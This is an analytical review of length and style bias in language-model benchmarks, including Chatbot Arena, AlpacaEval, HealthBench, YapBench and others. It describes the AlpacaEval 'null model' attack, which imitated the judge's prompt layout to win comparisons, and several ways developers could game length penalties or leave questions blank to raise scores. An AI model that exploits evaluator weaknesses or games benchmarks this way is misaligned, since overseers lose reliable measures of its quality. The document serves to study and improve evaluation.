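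The exception was the leaderboard for models that search the web, which had opened earlier that month. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, so it returned that leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference. Arena didn't describe the difference in its changelog entry, and by late October 2026 it had not recorded a reversal of the decision there.

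This exception is evidence that the effect of style on human preferences varies with the kind of request. In a web search, for example, a longer answer may cite more sources, which a user could value for reasons that don't apply to a chat about films. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of request may therefore correct too much or too little on another.

Style control remains in use. Arena's 2026 *FAQ* gives the ease of adding style features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena's published ranking software includes an extension for them. There is also indirect evidence that the main text ranking uses style control. After andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the top ten on Arena's site was missing from the published style-control data, a maintainer updated the data to match.

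In May 2026 Arena added a feature to the regression for each of two other biases, so that neither would count towards a model's strength. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

Correcting for screen position is easier to defend than correcting for length. An answer doesn't improve when it appears on the left, so removing that effect can't remove anything of value. But adding a paragraph may well improve an answer, so removing the effect of length could also remove a real difference in quality.

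### Tone, emojis and Llama 4 Maverick

Models can please voters in ways other than length and formatting. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version labelled "experimental" appeared on Chatbot Arena. According to the LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customized this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons for public inspection, added the downloadable version, and changed its rules.

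Two weeks later LMArena published an analysis of tone. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the models' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and counted the emojis. It then added tone and emoji count to the style-control regression and called this version *sentiment control*. With these controls, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time.

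Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena suspects that some of these replies answer requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. Correcting for tone in those cases would penalize a model for following the request.

Sentiment control could reduce the advantage of a model's cheerful tone, but it couldn't reveal that the tested model and the released one were different, so that problem needs a separate rule. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants its model's score listed before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be evaluated again.

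The policy still allows companies to test several variants privately before choosing one to release. A company that picks the variant with the most votes may also be picking the style voters liked best, and the regression corrects only for the features included in it.

### When the extra length is useful

The most serious objection to length control is that it can remove quality along with padding. Suppose two models answer many questions like the one about leap years. Half the questions need only one rule. Both models give it in the same number of words, and each wins half the time. The other questions need two rules. Model A gives both, model B gives only the first, and voters choose A's longer answer 90 percent of the time.

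In this data, A has no advantage when the answers are equally long and a large advantage when its answer is longer. Length can therefore explain every result in the regression, and the two models tie in the controlled ranking. But A is clearly better, and voters had a good reason for every vote that the correction discounts.

With many models, the length coefficient reflects both cases like this one and cases of pure padding. Arena uses one coefficient for all models, so it deducts the same amount for a given amount of extra length, whatever the text contains. That is too much for a model whose extra text is mostly useful and too little for one whose extra text is mostly filler.

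*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes an answer's success in a comparison to two factors. "Desirability" covers properties such as correctness that don't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. If longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for that information.

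The effect of length on quality judgments can depend heavily on content. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) presents a training method and uses an AI judge to compare the resulting reasoning with a baseline's on 600 pairs. The new method's reasoning was slightly longer on average (10,367 characters against 9,767), but the longer text won less than half of the comparisons. Longer reasoning won when the additional steps were useful and lost when they were unproductive. A single length coefficient would average these opposite results and describe neither case accurately. However, the researchers ran the test to defend their own method against a charge of length bias, and it concerned reasoning rather than visible answers.

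LMSYS acknowledged from the start that its analysis was observational. It used votes on whatever answers the models wrote instead of varying length in an experiment, so something else could make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS gave the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem. The post announced plans for randomized trials of length and formatting, but the sentiment analysis eight months later was still observational.

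One improvement is to add a separate measure of quality to the regression. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers, predicts each judge's scores from human scores of the same answers, and adds a length term as a check. With human scores included, the length term measures how the judge's preference for length differs from the human raters', rather than including everything that made longer answers better. The judges' scores still rose with length, but adding the term left the estimates of self-preference virtually unchanged, so length didn't explain why judges favoured their own answers.

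This method is only as good as the human scores, which may also be biased. AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, reports a test on about 650 instructions with four human ratings each. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of raters 62.2 percent of the time, while an individual human rater agreed with the majority of the others only 65.7 percent of the time. When one answer was noticeably longer, people chose it in 64 percent of cases, and three GPT-4 judges chose it in 65 to 68 percent.

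AlpacaEval's developers suspect that the human raters were biased. The figures are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the longer answers in this collection were better. In that case, setting the length term to zero would remove a correct preference that the judges shared with people.

### Models that never write short answers

Even if extra length had no value, the regression would need data on each model's wins and losses at different lengths relative to the baseline to measure the effect of length. Statisticians call this requirement *positivity*. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model meets it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no evidence of how it would do at equal length, so the controlled win rate is a guess based on the shape of the formula.

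In the earlier worked example, suppose that the model's answers are longer than the baseline's on every instruction, by at least three times the standard deviation of the length gaps. The tanh function is then almost exactly 1, so the length term hardly varies and the verdicts determine only the sum of the model and length terms, 0.81. A model term of 0.2 with a length term of 0.61 fits the data as well as a model term of 0.81 with a length term of zero. The first pair gives a controlled win rate of 55 percent, while the second gives 69 percent, which is the uncorrected win rate.

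The regularization that protects against truncated answers penalizes large length coefficients, so it pushes the estimate towards the second pair. In principle, a developer could therefore avoid much of the correction by padding every answer by a similar amount. Few real models are that uniform, but the estimate becomes less reliable as more of a model's answers fall on the same side of the baseline.

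*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes a possible case. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on answers from a stronger model, which made Llama's answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The trained model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score seemed too high given its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, where it improved only from 41.5 to 43.9 while the best of the other training methods reached 49.1. The paper suggests a failure of positivity as the cause but doesn't confirm it. Another possible cause is that learning from a stronger model improved open-ended answers, which AlpacaEval tests, more than factual ones.

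The suggested remedy is to prompt such a model for shorter or longer answers until the data include both. This would provide the missing comparisons, but it would also mean judging the model partly on answers it wouldn't normally give.

Arena is less affected by this problem because it estimates its coefficient from the votes on all models together. If one model always writes long responses, the votes on other models still show how much voters favour length in general. The correction for that model then assumes that voters treat its extra text the same way they treat other models' extra text.

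### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

In October 2024, AlpacaEval's length control helped a program that answered no questions reach first place. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction. Texts that simply boasted or appealed to the judge won less than 1 percent of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so that the judge misread which answers it was supposed to compare. An automated search for a better opening, which used none of AlpacaEval's instructions, made the text more effective.

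| Entry | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Null model, written by hand | 59.5 | 76.8 |
| Null model, after automated search | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Best entry verified by AlpacaEval | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| Best entry submitted by the community | 77.6 | 78.5 |

The attack mainly exploited a weakness in the judge, and it also worked on two benchmarks that the researchers scored without length control. On AlpacaEval, however, length control made the attack more successful. The null model was just behind the best community entry by raw win rate but eight points ahead by length-controlled win rate. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the constant text being short. The regression adjusted its score as it would for any other concise answer, estimating that it would have won even more often at the baseline's length, which makes no sense for a text with no relevant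 content.

In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, one of the researchers, posting as xszheng2020 (2024), asked for the null model to be added to the leaderboard. Yann Dubois, the lead author of the length-control method, replied that he would normally refuse such a submission, but saw value in telling people about potential problems. He accepted it on the condition that its name include the word "adversarial" and that the constant text be easy for others to find.

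According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, so it includes no models from 2025 or 2026. The entry with the highest length-controlled win rate is still the null model.

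## Length penalties, length matching and controlled rewriting

The regressions behind AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts in finished comparisons. Evaluators can also deduct points for length at a fixed rate, compare only answers of similar length, or rewrite an answer at a different length and see how its score changes. Each approach depends on an assumption about what extra text is worth, and a developer who knows the assumption can often exploit it.

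### A fixed price per character

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric, and experts wrote more than 48,000 rubric items for the whole set. HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 physician-written conversations about clinical consultations, documentation and research.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that rubrics like these can reward length, and adds that unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians. It therefore reports an adjusted score next to the raw one:

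adjusted score = raw score − rate × (average length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the number of characters in the final answer, so reasoning tokens don't count. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rate is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw HealthBench score of 55.6, with answers averaging 1,764 characters. That is 236 characters below the 2,000-character reference length, and the adjustment is 2.99 points per 500 characters, so its score rose 1.4 points to 57.0. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the eight OpenAI models tested, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The adjustment lowered its score by 13.3 points to 50.9, the lowest of the eight.

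Long answers don't guarantee a high raw score, however. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 again wrote the longest answers of the eight, averaging 4,863 characters, and had the lowest score even before the adjustment.

The adjustment can also determine whether a new model counts as an improvement. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment (31.1 against 33.8). But its answers were 538 characters shorter, and after the adjustment it led by 1.6 points. OpenAI describes this result as improved performance.

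Only the penalty rate affects the order of the models, since changing the reference length of 2,000 characters would add or subtract the same number of points for all of them. If OpenAI had applied the HealthBench Professional rate of 1.47 to HealthBench, GPT-5.1 would have stayed ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 57.7 to 56.3.

OpenAI's system cards give the length-penalty rates but refer readers to the paper that introduced HealthBench Professional for their derivation. The rates vary widely between versions of the benchmark, from 3.92 for HealthBench Hard to 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. This spread suggests that OpenAI fitted each rate to the effect of length on that version's scores, rather than basing it on the value of a reader's time. If so, the rates have the same weakness as the length coefficient in a regression, because they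 include the value of useful extra text as well as the effect of padding.

### How the penalty changes the order of Claude and GPT models

Anthropic applies OpenAI's method to its own models, so the two companies' scores can be roughly compared. The Claude scores come from Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected that September after OpenAI found a misconfiguration in its tests.

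| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.7 | 60 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

On HealthBench, Opus 5 drops from first place to third after the adjustment, and Fable 5.1 takes the lead. On HealthBench Professional, both Claude models lead before the adjustment, but Astra leads after it and Opus 5 comes last.

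The average length of a model's answers can be calculated from the gap between its raw and length-adjusted scores. By this calculation, Fable 5.1, a Claude model, averaged about 3,100 characters on HealthBench and 6,100 on HealthBench Professional. Astra averaged 1,760 and 3,185, so Fable 5.1 wrote nearly twice as much.

Comparisons between the two companies need caution because Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and ran its models at maximum effort. A different grader could easily move a score by the two or three points that separate some of these models. The swap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on HealthBench is more reliable because the same grader scored both, although Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with safety filters that passed some requests to Opus 5.

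Which model ranks higher also depends on the length penalty rate. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1's raw score is 6 points higher than Astra's and its answers are about 2,900 characters longer, so any penalty above roughly 1 point per 500 characters puts Astra ahead. On HealthBench, Fable 5.1 leads by 9.8 raw points with about 1,400 extra characters, so Astra would overtake it only if the penalty exceeded 3.6 points per 500 characters.

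OpenAI therefore set the rate that puts its own model first on HealthBench Professional. But it probably didn't choose its rates with this comparison in mind, because it published the same ones with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before any of the four models in the table came out.

### Exploiting a length penalty

A length penalty with a fixed rate treats 500 characters as the same burden on the reader whatever the question. A reply about whether to call an ambulance should probably be very short, while a comparison of five drugs for a patient with kidney disease may need several thousand characters.

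The HealthBench adjustment also counts absolute length, whereas Arena's style control divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. Suppose a rubric gives 50 points for each of the two leap-year rules from the first section, and we apply the HealthBench rate. The complete answer scores 111.5, the padded one 110.6 and the terse one 61.8. This order is right, because the terse answer loses 50 points for omitting a rule. But tripling the length of the complete answer lowers its score by less than one point, while tripling a 4,000-character answer would lower its score by 48.

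A developer can raise a model's adjusted HealthBench score by cutting any passage that earns less than 2.99 points per 500 characters. Much of that text may be padding, but some of it could be a useful warning that the rubric's writers didn't think to include. Abbreviations also raise the adjusted score. Writing "HTN" for "hypertension" saves nine characters but makes the answer harder for a patient to understand.

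Under the published formula, a blank reply would gain 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, so a model could in principle raise its score by not answering. No model in OpenAI's results scores low enough to benefit from leaving every question blank. But a model that could recognise the questions it would do very badly on might gain by leaving those blank, much as truncating the losing answers raised a model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval. Requiring a minimum raw score for the bonus would prevent this.

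OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the prompts, so models can't adapt to it during the test. But the penalty rates are public, so developers can still train models to write shorter answers.

WildBench, a 2024 benchmark built from real users' requests, used an earlier and cruder length penalty. Its AI judge compared each answer with a baseline model's and rated it much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse. WildBench counted a slight win as a tie if the winning answer was longer than the other by more than a set number of characters.

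This rule assumes that padding can produce a narrow win but not a clear one. Unlike a per-character penalty, it doesn't change the result when the difference in quality is large. But it ignores length gaps below the margin, so a developer could pad answers to just under it. It also turns narrow wins that came from useful extra content into ties.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Evaluators can compare answers of similar length instead of penalizing extra text. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, argues that such answers should have similar information mass (the amount of information in an answer), so the verdict should depend mostly on desirability (qualities such as correctness).

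AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' version of AlpacaEval, has several reference answers to each instruction instead of one, with one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same band, so a 350-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a prompt designed to improve the quality of its answers, which raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.00 to 70.16 percent. Some of that gain may have come from length, and comparing the new answers with references of similar length should remove that part.

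Length matching is only as precise as its bands. A 399-word answer and a 201-word reference fall in the same band, though the answer is nearly twice as long. By comparison, Zarei and colleagues used a word budget that kept each summary within 10 percent of its target length. Narrower bands would make the matches closer but would require more reference answers.

Answers of equal length can contain different amounts of information. A 45-word answer could give the two leap-year rules surrounded by pleasantries, or it could give the rules, the reason for them and an example. A judge that prefers the second is responding to its greater information density. Scores for length-matched answers therefore still reflect differences in density, which is an advantage if the extra information is useful. However, the judge may also reward irrelevant facts, such as those about Pope Gregory XIII.

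The method assumes that the reference answers are equally good in every band. A model asked for 900 words about a simple question may have to pad its answer, and one asked for 100 words about a complicated question may have to leave out something important. A developer could exploit this by finding the band with the weakest references and training a model to write answers of that length. The model would then win more often without improving its content.

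### Stating the limit in the prompt

With AdapAlpaca, the model chooses a length and the evaluator finds a reference to match. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) instead added a word limit to each instruction in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer that exceeded it lost automatically.

Telling every model the length limit before it answers is fairer to a model that can write concisely but normally doesn't. It also resembles ordinary use, since people often ask for a summary of at most 100 words. But the score then combines the quality of the answer with the ability to stay within a limit. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit almost half the time, so many of its losses were due to length, regardless of content.

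*LIFEBench* (2025) tests compliance with length instructions separately. It covers 26 models and targets from 16 to 8,192 words, in English and Chinese. Most models met short targets reasonably well but did much worse above a certain length. Results like these are a reason to report the violation rate next to the win rate, so that readers can tell a model that writes poor short answers from one that can't keep to a limit.

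Taking the limit from the shortest of three answers assumes that this answer was long enough. If it left out something essential, the limit may force every model to leave out something too. Because the limit is only a maximum, a judge that favours length will still favour the model that uses its whole allowance. A developer's best strategy is then to train a model to stop just below the limit, whether or not the last sentences are useful. Tables and strings of abbreviations can also get around a word limit by fitting more content into each counted word.

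### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber et al.) estimates how much a reward model's score would change if an answer were longer but otherwise the same. It rewrites each answer twice so that the rewriter's incidental changes, such as corrected typos, cancel out.

Suppose that length adds 1 point to the reward model's score, and that the rewriter's tidying adds 0.6 points. Once the rewriter has tidied a text, rewriting it again adds nothing more. We start with a long answer that scores 5.0 and a short one that scores 4.0, then rewrite each to the other length and back again:

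| Starting answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect of length from original and first rewrite | Effect of length from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.0 | 4.6 (short) | 5.6 (long) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Short | 4.0 | 5.6 (long) | 4.6 (short) | 1.6 | 1.0 |

For the long answer, comparing the original with the first rewrite understates the effect of length, because the gain from tidying partly offsets the loss from shortening. For the short answer, the same comparison overstates the effect, because it includes the gain from tidying. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure in both cases, because both include the 0.6 points from tidying, which cancel out when the scores are subtracted.

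In this example, the errors from a single rewrite would average out if there were equal numbers of long and short starting answers, but not if most were long or most were short. The double rewrite does not depend on that balance.

The rewriter can make incidental changes, as long as they affect the score by the same amount in both rewrites. If each rewrite makes the text more formal, the second will be more formal than the first, and the estimate will include some of the effect of formality. The method also fails to isolate length if the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens a text.

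A rewriter that shortens a long answer may also delete facts that it can't recover when it lengthens the text again. The second rewrite would then be as long as the original but contain fewer facts. The comparison would show how the reward model responds to the rewriter's padding, which would help detect verbosity bias but would measure little of the original text's value. Researchers could check for lost facts by comparing all three versions.

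RATE measures how length affects a rater's scores on average. It doesn't rank the models that write the answers, so their developers have little opportunity to exploit it. A reward model's developer has more, because training the reward model to score pairs of rewrites equally could bring the measured effect close to zero while leaving a preference for other kinds of padding. Testing with a different rewriter would make that preference easier to detect.

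### What happens to a long answer that deserves its length

Suppose a doctor asks which of several drugs to give a patient with kidney disease. One model writes 5,000 characters, including the dose adjustments the doctor needs. Another writes 2,500 characters and leaves them out. A good evaluation should score the longer answer higher.

The HealthBench Professional penalty subtracts 7.35 points for the extra 2,500 characters. The longer answer still scores higher if the dose adjustments add more than that on the rubric, which is likely if the rubric's writers considered them essential. The HealthBench rate would subtract almost 15 points. The penalty can therefore be too severe, but useful content can offset it by adding rubric points.

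WildBench's rule would not change the result if the judge rated the longer answer much better. If the judge rated it only slightly better, a gap of 2,500 characters would probably turn the win into a tie.

AdapAlpaca would compare each answer with a reference in its own length band, not with the other answer. The longer answer would have to beat a reference that might also include the dose adjustments, while the shorter one might be compared with a reference that also left them out. The first model would then get no credit for recognising that the question needed a long answer, even though choosing the right length is part of answering well.

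If the prompt set a limit of 2,500 characters, the longer answer would lose automatically. That is reasonable if the doctor asked for the limit, since a capable model could have met it by cutting something less important than the doses. But if the evaluator imposed the limit and the essential content doesn't fit, the evaluator can't tell from the test which model would have helped the doctor most.

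RATE would not evaluate either answer. A rewriter might remove the dose adjustments when shortening the longer answer, then add general advice when lengthening it again. Both rewrites would lack the dose adjustments, so the difference between their scores would show how much the general advice changed the reward model's score. Subtracting that difference from the original answer's score would make sense only if the original's extra text were as dispensable as the general advice.

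## Measuring excess text, repetition and surprise

Corrections for length adjust a rater's verdict, so they keep the rater's mistakes. Researchers can instead measure how much longer a text is than the shortest good answer, how much of it a summary can drop, how many of its words carry content, or how predictable it is. These measures are easy to compute, but most of them can score a false answer as highly as a true one.

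### Characters beyond the shortest good answer

Borisov and colleagues use their 304 minimal sufficient answers to score models in a benchmark called YapBench, which they published in January 2026. An answer's YapScore is the number of characters it has beyond the minimal sufficient answer, ignoring Markdown symbols:

YapScore = max(0, answer length − minimal sufficient length)

For the question "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal sufficient answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and scores 12. If the model adds that the novel came out in 1949, the score rises further, even though the addition is true.

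The prompts include 60 unclear messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code or a single command. For each model, the researchers take the median YapScore in each category and average the three medians to get its YapIndex, so a lower number means less excess text. They evaluated 62 models, 14 of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 76 entries. Some of the results, in excess characters:

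| Rank | Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| 12 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| 14 | GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

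GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored best. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all added facts about the planet's size.

Models with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same YapIndex, but Claude's excess text is mainly in replies to unclear messages and Grok's is in replies to factual questions. Reasoning had no consistent effect on excess text in the visible answer. It left Claude Opus 4.5's YapIndex almost unchanged, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 426 to 215, and raised Qwen Plus's from 267 to 800.

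Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. If there were no trend, a sample of 57 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 12 percent of the time. Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences in wordiness mainly to training, though models may also write more when they are unsure, a behavior other researchers call verbosity compensation. The published ranking stops at December 2025, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models in the HealthBench comparison came out, but Borisov and colleagues keep an online leaderboard for newer models.

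YapBench doesn't check whether an answer is correct. "Aldous Huxley" also has 13 characters, so as an answer to the question about *1984* it would get a perfect score of 0, and so would a blank reply. Borisov and colleagues argue that correctness needn't be checked because almost any current model can answer such easy questions. That is plausible for the core answer but not for the text around it. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though its own reply gave 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto. A false sentence like this raises the YapScore as much as a true one of the same length.

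Some of the excess text is useful. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. Without the explanation, someone who expected the Sahara could easily take the answer for a mistake.

The larger limitation is that Borisov and colleagues chose only prompts for which a short answer is best. A model that answered every request in one line would do very well on YapBench, even though one line would be too little for a doctor asking about five drugs for a patient with kidney disease. The researchers plan to add tasks that need detail as a control, but those tasks often have no agreed shortest answer, so they would need a different kind of reference.

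A companion measure, YapTax, is the cost of the excess tokens, calculated by multiplying their number by the price per token. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex but the ninth-highest YapTax, $1.39 per 1,000 prompts, because its tokens were expensive. YapTax also averages over all prompts instead of taking medians, so a few very long answers can raise it without changing the YapIndex.

### Answers that run to the limit

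Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, measured how often models write extremely long answers. They wrote nine kinds of prompt that invite length, gave nine models 100 prompts of each kind four times over, and stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens. For thresholds of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, they report a cap-saturation rate:

cap-saturation rate = answers that reach the threshold / all answers

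If 120 of 400 answers reach 3,000 tokens, the rate at that threshold is 30 percent.

One of the prompts asks for 1,200 trivia questions about space exploration in a single response. Even at ten tokens per question, a full answer would need 12,000 tokens, so a model that hits the cap is following the request, while a model that refuses can get a better score. Gemma 2 9B refused 78 percent of the prompts that demanded an extreme length, while GPT-5 refused 10 percent. The rate at which models hit the cap is therefore a poor measure of verbosity, though it is a reasonable measure of how easily a user can run up an operator's costs, which was the researchers' main concern.

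However, some of the text was clearly excessive. Models sometimes generated an apology that the full task would take too long and a promise of a short version, followed by several thousand tokens of text.

Feiglin and colleagues also tested a remedy, a fixed reminder that asks for a concise and precise response. To see whether it harmed normal use, they applied it to ordinary prompts from a public collection of chats and had an AI judge rate each reply as a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. Results for four of the models:

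| Model | Average tokens, no reminder | Average tokens, with reminder | Full answers, no reminder (%) | Full answers, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8 | 45.5 |

Gemini's answers became 92 percent shorter, but the share of full answers fell from 93 to 55 percent. Almost all the lost full answers became partial ones, so the models mostly kept the main point and dropped supporting detail. The judge may have wrongly rated some short answers as incomplete, although people who checked 100 of its ratings mostly agreed. The reminder therefore removed at least some text that was not excess.

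GPT-5 lost nothing, but its figures are hard to compare with the others because Feiglin and colleagues used the token counts that providers report. For GPT-5, those counts probably include reasoning tokens, so its visible answers may have shrunk by much more or much less than the 29 percent in the table.

### Sorting an answer by what each part does

A character count doesn't show what the extra text contains. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) assigned each passage in 500 answers from ten models to one of six categories. A category's share is its token count divided by the answer's token count.

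| Category | Example | Average share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant information | A remark about American recipes, after a question about who discovered America | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps of adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational text | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
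| Redundant information | A closing summary of the same answer | About 2% (the remainder) |

The padded leap-year answer shows how the method works and where it depends on the annotator's judgment. Of its 45 words, 16 are conversational ("Great question!" and so on) and 22 state the two rules. The other seven are "However, it is important to note that". An annotator who counts those seven as part of the rules would put the minimal answer at 64 percent of the text, while one who counts them as filler would put it at 49 percent.

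Two of the researchers marked the first 50 answers separately and agreed reasonably well, with an F-score of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). They disagreed mostly about redundant text, especially where an answer mixed repetition with new facts. When they had GPT-4o assign the categories, its score was only 0.39. A newer model might do better, but GPT-4o is too unreliable to apply this method to thousands of answers.

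The 42 percent figure comes from an older set of models. Much of the irrelevant text came from Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 models, which often kept writing long after they had answered. On a set of questions about tweets, Phi-3 Mini averaged 1,672 tokens per answer, while the human answers averaged four.

The method also counts a wrong answer as a minimal answer. If a model replied only "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, 100 percent of the text would fall in the best category.

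Poddar and colleagues then tried to remove the surplus by adding "Only provide the minimal answer" to the prompt. Cutting each answer off early would not have worked, because in about 19 percent of cases the minimal answer wasn't at the start. The added instruction shortened answers by about 60 percent on average, and their quality scores went up. But the quality score was ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's overlap with a human reference and favours short answers when the reference is short. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the shortened answers were better.

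### How far an answer can be compressed

If someone can shorten an answer a great deal without losing any of its meaning, it probably contained padding. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, turned this idea into a score that needs no reference answer. A language model compresses the answer in three ways: it paraphrases the main ideas, selects the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that isn't essential. A model then checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is the average of the three compressed lengths, each divided by the original length:

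ConCISE = (paraphrase / original + selected sentences / original + pruned text / original) / 3

All lengths are in words, and a higher score means a more concise answer. (The paper describes the compressed lengths as differences from the original, but that would reverse the scale.)

For the padded 45-word leap-year answer, a model might write a 14-word paraphrase, select the two sentences that contain the rules (29 words), and prune the text to 12 words. The score would be (14 + 29 + 12) / (3 × 45), or 0.41. For the complete 15-word answer, lengths of 14, 15 and 9 words would give 0.84. The measure therefore detects the padding without anyone writing a minimal sufficient answer for comparison.

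But ConCISE compares the compressed versions only with the original answer. If the complete answer wrongly gave the second rule as divisibility by 500 instead of 400, all the lengths would stay the same and the score would still be 0.84. Irrelevant facts also remain after compression. If the answer added that Pope Gregory XIII introduced the rule in 1582, every compressed version would have to keep that fact to pass the check. ConCISE can therefore detect wordy phrasing and repetition, but not information that nobody asked for.

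Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a padded version of each answer, and three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model did the compressing. When people picked the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched their choice 90 to 94 percent of the time. A GPT model asked to pick directly matched it only 39 percent of the time.

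These results are weaker than they look, because the padded versions were supposed to be notably longer than the originals, and a rule that always picked the shorter answer might have matched people's choices just as often. The researchers didn't test such a rule, so we can't tell whether the three compressions improve on a word count. They also acknowledge that what counts as "non-essential" depends on the field. A model may classify a bank's regulatory disclosure as redundant even though it is necessary.

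### Content words

Linguists have long measured *lexical density*, the share of words in a text that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, combined this share with a measure of how new the words are:

lexical density = (content words / all words) × novelty

The novelty score uses TF-IDF, a standard weighting that is higher for words that appear often in one passage but rarely in the others. A message's density is the share of its words that carry content, multiplied by its novelty. If seven of its eight words carry content and its novelty is 0.8, its density is 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7.

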